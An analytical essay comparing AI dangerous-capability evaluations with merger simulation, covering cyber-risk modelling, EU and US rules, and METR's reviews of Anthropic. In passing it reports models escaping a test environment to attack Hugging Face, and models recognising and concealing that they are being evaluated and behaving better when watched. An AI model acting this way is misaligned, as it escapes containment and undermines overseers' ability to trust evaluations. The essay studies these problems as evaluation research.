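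Suppose the chance at one step is 38 percent without AI. An expert might put it at 42 percent if the AI can solve a task of medium difficulty, and 50 percent if it can solve the hardest. Once the experts have filled in a table of these estimates, an evaluator can test a new AI model, find the hardest task it solves and look up the probability. The evaluator can then update the risk estimate for each new model without interviewing the experts again.

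This is a lot of work for the experts. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert made 50 estimates, each with a lowest and highest plausible value. They then discussed the results as a group and made all the estimates again. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only this kind of attack. For the other eight kinds, the researchers used estimates from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to answer as five different imaginary experts.

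In the ransomware scenario, the AI's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Overall, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight kinds of attack may therefore be too low, and there are no human estimates to check them against.

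With the best AI available in October 2025, the estimated risk rose for seven of the nine kinds of attack and fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The researchers think that AI tools might have caused some attackers more trouble than they were worth, but they also found a statistical reason for the fall. They calculated the average of an uncertain quantity with the formula

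average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose an attack without AI would most likely cause $1 million in damage but could cause anywhere from $0.5 million to $19.5 million, with an average of $4 million. With AI, the imaginary experts put the most likely damage at $1.5 million and the range at $1 million to $3.5 million, which gives an average of $1.75 million. The average falls by more than half even though the most likely damage rises by half, only because the second range is narrower. The AI often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

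Murray and colleagues are open about such problems and advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They also acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to an attacker's chance of success, so the connection depends entirely on the experts' judgement. They had no suitable benchmark for steps that involve deceiving people, so they used the hacking scores instead. The table's top row covers an AI model that solves all the tasks, so a much more capable successor would get the same risk estimate.

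Experts could instead estimate the annual damage directly, which would save them dozens of guesses and might let them account for things that a chain of steps leaves out, such as how defenders would respond. The best argument for estimating each step is the one Werden made for merger simulation, that critics can challenge the assumptions one at a time. Two experts who give totals of $10 million and $100 million may have no idea why they differ, but if they have estimated each step, they can see whether the cause is the number of attackers or the damage per attack.

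Other researchers have used simpler models. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* reports a pilot survey that GovAI, a research organisation, ran in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos. Cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance that a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next, would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they were asked to suppose that AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to produce elite-level attack tools. The survey did not test whether AI has this ability, which only an evaluation can show.

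### How uncertain is the total?

In the example of 50 attempts a year, the expected loss with AI was $15 million. Suppose each of the three numbers could be three times too high or three times too low:

| | All low | Central | All high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 17 | 50 | 150 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| Loss per success | $1.7 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Expected annual loss | $0.6 million | $15 million | $405 million |

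Each of the three numbers has a ninefold range, so the highest total is 729 times the lowest (9 × 9 × 9). A regulator could justify almost any decision by choosing a figure from this range.

If the errors are independent, all three numbers are unlikely to be wrong by the full amount in the same direction. If each threefold range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the total is about $2 million to $100 million. This range is still 45-fold, but much narrower than 729-fold.

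However, the errors may not be independent. An expert who thinks that AI will attract many more attackers may also expect those attackers to succeed more often and do more damage. SaferAI's researchers allowed for this by taking all the numbers in each simulated outcome from a single expert. If they had combined one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of the damage, high and low estimates would have partly cancelled out, and the total would have looked more certain than it was.

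Estimates of how much AI changes the expected loss are sometimes safer to rely on than estimates of the total loss. In the example, AI triples the expected loss because it triples the success rate, whether there are 17 attempts a year or 150. This advantage disappears if AI also changes the number of attempts or the damage, and in SaferAI's models it often changed both.

An analyst can also present the whole range of outcomes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams that link uncertain quantities and show how evidence about one should change estimates of the others. A regulator could then ask how likely the damage is to exceed a certain amount, which the average alone does not show. But the network's results are only as reliable as the estimates that go into it. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably handles rare catastrophes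 badly, because experts struggle to judge the size and likelihood of extreme events.

### Evidence from outside the tests

To find out whether evaluations predict misuse, researchers would need to compare a model's test results with how people used it after its release. There is little evidence for making this comparison. Murray and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was too little information on harm caused by AI to check risk models properly. They made a partial exception for biological weapons, because the absence of attacks in recent years limits how high the risk can have been.

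Individual events show that AI models can attack systems outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating how well some of its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the police about the attack before learning where it had come from. The breach was serious, though its immediate effects were limited. Because nobody had misused a released product, the event is better evidence of what the models could do than of how often criminals will use them.

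The AI Security Institute has also tried models on a real system, a staging copy of its own research platform. It reports that the models helped its staff find several real faults over two weeks, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. This supports the view that the skills models show on artificial networks carry over to real ones. But a criminal would have neither the help of the institute's staff nor permission to look.

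Some deliberate misuse of AI is documented. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* cites a 2025 Anthropic report as evidence that, in less than a year, attackers went from using AI as an assistant to using AI agents that carry out multi-stage attacks. Researchers at Google studied more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose realistic scenarios and find the steps where AI saves attackers the most effort. Such records help evaluators decide what to test, but they don't show whether a model that scores twice as high causes twice the harm.

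The comparison would be difficult even with better records, because companies release their models with safeguards that the evaluators had turned off. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get around these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. But real attempts are not independent, because OpenAI places tighter limits on suspicious accounts, while an attacker who finds a trick that works can use it again.

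If a model does very well on a hacking test but almost nobody misuses it after release, the test may have exaggerated the danger, or the safeguards may have worked. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions only to security professionals it has approved, so the people with the fullest access are not a random sample of users. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and companies that are attacked often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

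Defenders also use AI, and GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that it could improve defence enough to reduce cybercrime overall. Total losses could then fall even while AI made individual attackers more dangerous, so a researcher who looked only at total losses might wrongly conclude that the evaluations had been false alarms.

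## What do AI laws now require of this evidence?

The European Union has the most detailed rules for testing AI models. The developer of a very capable model must test it, estimate the risks and explain why they are acceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand access to the model and run its own tests. California mainly requires developers to publish what they do, and the British government tests models only if their developers agree. In all three places, a company can release a model before any official has reviewed its tests, whereas companies planning a large merger must wait for officials to review the deal.

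### What developers must show in Europe

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose harmful effects could spread across the EU. The main duties are in *Article 55* (reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which has applied since August 2025. Developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

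The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, though following it is not conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

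Signatories must do roughly what SaferAI's researchers did for cyberattacks: write scenarios, model how the harm would occur, and estimate its probability and severity. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". A single word gives a critic much less to check than a chain of numbers, although signatories must also describe the results of their risk modelling.

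The Code is stricter about the tests themselves, which must be scientifically rigorous and reproducible. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must also work hard to elicit a model's abilities, using methods that minimise the chance of the model hiding them and that match the skills of likely attackers. Models often do much better when they can work for longer, so a company that let them work only briefly in tests would struggle to defend a reassuring score.

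The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers that it defines itself, based mainly on what a model can do. It may proceed only if the risk meets the company's own criteria with a safety margin. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Any margin a company chooses today is largely a guess, because AI developers have hardly begun to collect such a record, which took merger economists more than two decades.

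The developer therefore sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether its own product has passed. Merging companies also submit evidence in their own favour, but they don't get to choose how large a price rise is too large. The Code's main safeguard against a lenient developer is the paperwork. Each company must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, a Model Report that includes:

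- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model
- all relevant test results, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test and elicited the model's abilities
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test

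Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they are too few to reliably find an occasional fault. If something went wrong in 5 percent of the runs, five random samples would include a faulty one only about 23 percent of the time. With 60 samples, the chance would be about 95 percent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it won't receive them automatically.

These requirements come fairly close to the standard that Werden and colleagues proposed for merger simulation, which is to justify each assumption or test how varying it changes the results. Signatories must explain their assumptions, but the Code does not explicitly require them to rerun the risk model with different ones. A signatory could report that the number of attackers is uncertain without showing that a plausible change in that number would triple the expected harm.

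The company must submit the report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days later. Millions of people could therefore be using a model before the AI Office has read the full case for its safety.

Outside evaluators might catch problems earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators assess the model unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. If no outside evaluator took part, the company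 must explain in its report which exception applied.

After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to keep testing the model. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not hold back the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Its powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The most important power for evaluations is in the European Commission's *Article 92* (text current to late July 2026). The AI Office may evaluate a model itself if a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the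 Commission's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use it) or by other means, including source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that companies face fines if they refuse access or supply incomplete or misleading information.

With that access, an official who doubts a low score can change the prompts or the budget and run the test again. Nuon's consultants could not do this in the Dutch electricity case. But reproducing a company's exact score may also require its tasks and scoring software, which the Model Report only has to describe. The AI Office will also need people who can do this work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, already gives the office technical assistance.

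At the start of December 2026 these powers were four months old, and there was no well-known case of the AI Office using them to test a model, so it remains unclear how demanding the rules are in practice. The European Commission has published guidelines on how it reads the AI Act, but its *General FAQ* states that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A phrase like "state of the art" will stay vague until someone goes to court over it.

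### America, Britain and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly a disclosure law. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

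SB 53 sets no standard for the tests. Its closest equivalent is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

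New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments replaced most of the text with language modelled on California's law. Companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

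Congress has not passed a general law requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models under voluntary agreements. Britain also relies on voluntary agreements. Its AI Security Institute probably has more experience testing advanced models than any other government body, but no statute gives it the right to access them.

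China does set pass marks. Under rules from 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The accompanying technical standard calls for a person to check the model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and for at least 90 percent of the answers to be acceptable. A pass mark is easy to apply, but the questions mostly concern forbidden content, so a high score is little evidence of whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

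| | EU (Code signatories) | California | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test? | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | The developer or a firm it hires |
| What must the developer justify? | Why the risk is acceptable | Any redactions | Nothing by law | That the model reaches the pass marks |
| Must it report uncertainty? | Yes | No specific duty | No | No |
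| Who sees the underlying data? | The AI Office gets results and samples; the public may get a summary | The state and public get summaries | The institute, for its own tests | Regulators, on inspection |
| Can the regulator repeat the test? | Yes, since August 2026 | SB 53 gives no such power | Only while the developer agrees | Companies must assist inspectors |

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's 2026 work at Anthropic is the clearest example of how much an outsider can learn when a company cooperates, and how little of that may reach the public. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next, there may be less and less time to check each one before its successor arrives.

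Anthropic gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access" (quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz 2026), including training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and staff interviews. The access lasted from August 12 to October 29, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

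Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks into one score, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

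That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Merger economists face the same problem when they choose the shape of the demand curve. METR reported how far the result moved, as Werden and colleagues would have wanted.

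Readers cannot check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

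METR reports that Anthropic removed the details because they were confidential and might help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, gave similar reasons, calling the details commercially sensitive, but acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, because if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing instructions for speeding it up would make the danger worse. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

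The argument does not justify keeping the evidence from a regulator bound by confidentiality. Under the Code, the AI Office gets unredacted Model Reports, except where national security laws require redactions. But a company must submit a Model Report only for a model it puts on the EU market, and some of METR's most useful data came from models that Anthropic had not released. California's rule on internal use comes closer to addressing this gap, but the state gets only summaries.

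### A factor of two

The assessment also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

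The wording matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated if the company observes or expects it to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. She judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

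An estimate of 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2 when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Readers of the public report would have thought that Anthropic was still below its threshold, without the information in the private report that it might not be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

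The redactions also make one part of the threshold harder to check than the other. Outsiders can use the published index scores to check, to some extent, how fast progress is. But METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October was subjective, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause.

### Who controls an independent review?

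METR's terms with Anthropic changed between reviews. To check Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and worked under an unpaid agreement that let the company review and edit the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. By November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information.

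These terms do not show that Anthropic distorted METR's findings, and METR published some that were uncomfortable for the company. But readers cannot see reviews that a developer vetoes, or reviews that an evaluator never writes because the developer refused access. In a merger trial, an opposing expert can criticize a company's evidence without the company's consent. METR also depends on AI companies for access to the models it tests, and on several of them for free use of those models in its other research.

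The Code gives outside evaluators some protection. When a company includes an evaluator's report in its Model Report, the evaluator should keep control over publishing the findings, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. That exception could be large, because the company usually writes the confidentiality agreement.

### A verdict without a court

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the quality of an AI capability evaluation. The closest thing to a ruling is probably METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model.

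METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and METR had previously found that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR studied a similar possibility that autumn.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the February report alone. By its May review, however, it had results from its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field. The European Commission also relied on other evidence in the Volvo case, where it set the simulation aside and blocked the merger. But the Commission was deciding whether Volvo could go ahead, while METR could only recommend better surveys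 and further evidence, and Claude Opus 4.6 was already on the market.

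## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey much as judges have criticized merger simulations, by asking where the numbers came from and whether other evidence was consistent with them. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of merger simulation with AI evaluation, so the case for applying lessons from one to the other rests on argument rather than research findings.

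The nearest work draws on other parts of economics or on medicine, not on mergers. *XChoice* (2026) uses structural estimation to judge whether AI models weigh options the way people do. It starts from the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern in past data may break down when a policy changes the conditions behind it. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) takes drug trials as a guide, because the size of a trial limits how strong a claim it can support.

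### Failures that match

In the Oracle case, the judge dismissed the simulation because he had rejected the market shares it relied on. In the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber test, a configuration error gave the models extra starting access, and a developer contesting the result would probably point to that error first.

An analyst can also leave out a countermeasure. Shapiro's model of the AT&T merger left out Turner's arbitration offer, and the institute's network had no security staff to notice an intruder.

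Some assumptions can't be tested with the available data. Analysts can't infer the curvature of demand from prices near today's level, or an AI model's score at a budget of a billion tokens from its scores at 10 million and 100 million.

In both fields, conditions may also change after the decision. After Miller and Coors merged, the large brewers stopped competing as they had before. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that governments based their AI rules on the scale of a model's initial training just as companies were turning to models that become more capable by reasoning for longer when they answer.

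AI evaluators can repair the first three faults more easily than economists can. Shapiro would have needed a completely different model to include the arbitration offer, but the institute can correct its error, add defenders and run the test again. The institute spent five months building the network, but a hundred more runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 would cost roughly $17,000, and Thesis9 puts the quickest run at about $50. A rebuttal report in a merger case may cost more than $100,000. An evaluator can also learn more about the effect of effort by paying for more of it. An economist can't test the effect of a price rise in the same way, because no authority will ask two glue companies to raise their prices by a third for a few months to see how buyers respond.

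### Why merger simulation stalled

Authorities used merger simulation more and more until the mid-2010s, but its use then stagnated or fell, although data and computers kept improving. Budzinski and Noskova, writing in the competition policy magazine ProMarket, conclude that the success of such a tool depends more on the design of the legal proceedings than on advances in the method.

According to Budzinski and Noskova, merger simulation tends to be least accurate for the largest mergers, where accuracy matters most because authorities most often consider blocking them. These mergers are the most likely to change how firms compete, and a simulation leaves out such changes, which they call structural breaks.

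AI regulators will probably meet this problem more often, because the model that most needs testing is the one that differs most from its predecessors, and forecasts go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, which implies growth by a factor of 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which implies almost a factor of six. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded that trend too.

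Simulations also give an exact number, which creates a false sense of precision. The other side can then show that a small change in an input moves the number, and a judge may stop trusting the model even if nobody has challenged the direction of the effect. AI risk models are open to the same attack, since modest errors in three estimates can greatly change the total. A record of 12 successes in 12 runs is safer evidence because it counts things that happened. It is falsely precise only if somebody presents it as a 100 percent chance of breaking into any company. Anthropic's claim that AI had sped up its research "not yet by a factor of 2" was already falsely precise.

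The rest of the explanation is that few judges can assess a simulation themselves, so they listen to experts, who disagree. Budzinski and Noskova argue that a judge who can't identify the better model has an incentive to rule against whichever side bears the burden of proof. This unintentionally raises the standard of proof for quantitative evidence. *Antitrust Cancel Culture* (Rafkin and Kuykendall, 2021) examines the related idea that opposing economists cancel each other out in merger trials, which is more or less what the judge in the T-Mobile case concluded.

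Better-trained judges would not entirely solve this. *A Note on Competing Merger Simulation Models in Antitrust Cases* (Budzinski, 2008) shows that two models with incompatible predictions can fit the same merger equally well, so even an ideal procedure may not identify the better one. But the convergence that Andrews and Ormosi found in European cases suggests that such deadlocks may be less common in practice.

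In AI regulation, the effect of a deadlock would depend on the law. California's attorney general would presumably have to show that a developer's statement about risk was false or misleading, so a deadlock would favour the developer. The EU's Code of Practice asks the developer to justify the risk, so a deadlock should count against the developer. But the model may already be on the market when the argument starts, and it stays there unless the Commission acts.

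Two AI tests may also conflict less than they seem to. A developer defending GPT-6 Astra could point out that the model solved none of Irregular's elite challenges. A regulator could answer that the model solved 20 of Irregular's 22 narrower challenges at least once and broke into the institute's network in every completed run. These results can all be true. Two economists who predict price rises of 1 and 8 percent from the same merger cannot both be right, so a judge may reasonably decide that their predictions cancel out. Treating the AI tests the same way would be a mistake, because the model's failure against one target doesn't cancel its success against another.

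Budzinski and Noskova's explanation may account better for why simulation never became standard evidence than for when its use declined. They cite Volvo, Nuon, Oracle and AT&T, and the first three of those mergers were proposed by 2003. If courts were already a poor setting for simulation by then, it is hard to see why its use kept growing for another decade.

Budzinski and Noskova also point out that only large, well-equipped authorities can afford to run these models. The same is likely true of AI risk models. They suspect that more computing power, including AI, could make simulations harder still for courts to accept.

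### Differences that weaken the lessons

Two economists who disagree about a glue merger still share a theory of pricing in which firms maximize profit, and a judge can ask each of them what they assumed about demand, costs and competition. A Department of Justice workshop presentation argued that simulation moved merger analysis closer to science, and listed testable theories, clearly stated assumptions and replicable results as marks of a scientific method.

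AI evaluators can state their assumptions and let others repeat their tests, but they have no comparable theory of how a capability leads to harm. In the risk models of Murray and colleagues, only expert judgement connects a benchmark score to an attacker's chances. The models' formula just multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. It does not explain why a criminal would attack a hospital, or predict how many more would try if attacks became cheaper.

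The gap is even wider for loss of control, where people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites research showing that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow a model's general ability, so they may not measure safety separately. It also cites a concern, based on a comparison with the ape language studies of the 1970s, that researchers may see human-like scheming in AI systems without the theory or experimental controls to justify it.

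A shared theory can mislead everyone who uses it, as Bertrand pricing would have done in the beer merger. Even so, the merger lessons about whether a model fits the facts are harder to apply without a shared theory. An economist can check a pricing model against a firm's accounts, but there is no similar way to check an expert's estimate that solving a certain benchmark task raises an attacker's chances from 38 to 42 percent.

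AI evaluators have one large advantage: they can observe a capability directly. Nobody can merge two companies for a week as a test, but the AI Security Institute could watch the models find attack routes that it had not planted. Much of the judges' scepticism about merger simulation concerned prediction, so it applies less to a success that somebody else can reproduce. By Kaur's simple measure of the difference, if a test procedure raises a false alarm one time in a hundred, a reproduced harmful output multiplies by 100 the odds that the model can produce it. The judges' doubts become relevant again when a regulator argues from what a model can do to how much damage people will do with it.

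A developer can also keep observing a model after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and use, alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing. If monitoring reveals a problem, the developer can restrict access to a model it runs on its own computers, which is much easier than separating two merged companies. It cannot recall a model people have already downloaded.

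The biggest weakness in the comparison is that some AI harms are rare. A price rise affects nearly every buyer, so researchers were eventually able to compare predictions with outcomes for 101 mergers. Nobody can build a similar record for catastrophes, and Kaur's calculations show why test results are a poor substitute.

Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 prompt in 100 or to 1 in 200. The evaluator tries 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench, and gets no dangerous answers. The odds in favour of the lower rate are then

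((1 − lower rate) / (1 − higher rate))^520

or about 14 to 1. The same clean result is worth much less if the harm is rarer:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Probability of the lower rate after 520 safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 50.1% |

In the last row, the regulator has learned almost nothing. Even 100,000 prompts would not double the odds if the higher rate were below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur checked eight test suites against this kind of limit and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

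A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a team of testers would get a harmful result from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the team fails once to get a harmful result from a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the testers also succeeded against 90 percent of safe models, their failure would provide no evidence of safety. A regulator therefore needs to know how a test performs on both safe and unsafe models, but for catastrophic harms there may be no known unsafe model to try it on.

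AI models also change faster than markets usually do. Two merged companies may stay together for decades, so learning what their merger did to prices is worthwhile. By the time researchers have compared an AI model's test results with its effects, the developer may have replaced the model. The older comparison still helps if evaluators keep making the same kind of error, such as always giving a model too little time, but it helps less if the new model works differently. But developers release new models so often that researchers could collect comparisons much faster than merger economists did.

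### Differences that make the lessons matter more

An AI model produces its evidence during the test, and may behave differently because it is being tested. In merger cases, shoppers bought the glue, syrup or beer in an economist's data before anybody thought of using those purchases to judge a merger. The companies themselves do react to being reviewed. For example, Turner made its arbitration offer a week after the government sued.

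IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed that awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. An evaluator who searched its written output for signs of suspicion would have missed most of this awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that evaluation awareness undermines evaluations as evidence and that more capable models are expected to hide it better.

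A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 shows how large the effect can be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to do so. The rate fell to 7 percent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one task, and its author calls it very tentative.

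The effect does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and a false explanation moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. This may be compatible with the Fable result, because the sentence added in that case also stated what the benchmark measured.

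An agency that cannot test the shape of demand can choose the linear form to avoid exaggerating a price rise. An AI evaluator who doesn't know which way a test has changed a model's behaviour has no similarly cautious choice, so varying the set-up and reporting all the results matters more than in a merger case. A model's awareness that it is being tested also undermines Kaur's calculation, which assumes that each prompt is a roughly independent trial. If a model recognises the test once and behaves well throughout, 520 safe answers may provide little more evidence than one.

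The case for disclosure is stronger for AI than for mergers because the developer controls more of the evidence. Merging companies also present evidence in their own favour, but rivals, customers and market research firms hold much of the data an economist needs. Before an AI model is released, only its developer has it, and usually only the developer can supply a version without safeguards.

Courts have met a similar problem with other software. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies disputes in which the side with the software relied on its developer's own testimony or validation studies, leaving no room for independent evaluation. One group of cases concerned TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and one of these involved a request for the program's source code. A person facing prison has a much stronger claim to see the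 evidence than a member of the public curious about an AI model, but in both cases the developer's assurance is a poor substitute for an outside check.

Some developers are starting to let outsiders examine their tests. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week arrangement for the nonprofit's staff to work inside OpenAI and assess how well its internal evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This access is closer to a merger authority's data room than to a published score. But a merging company can go to court if the Commission withholds its final model, whereas Transluce had to negotiate its access with OpenAI.

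## How might a regulator weigh an AI evaluation?

Judges and agencies asked much the same things of one merger simulation after another. A regulator could put the same questions to an AI test:

- Does the test fit the harm at issue? Hall's model of the boat engine market ignored events that had plainly moved Brunswick's share.
- Are the decisive inputs sound? The Oracle simulation used market shares that the judge had rejected.
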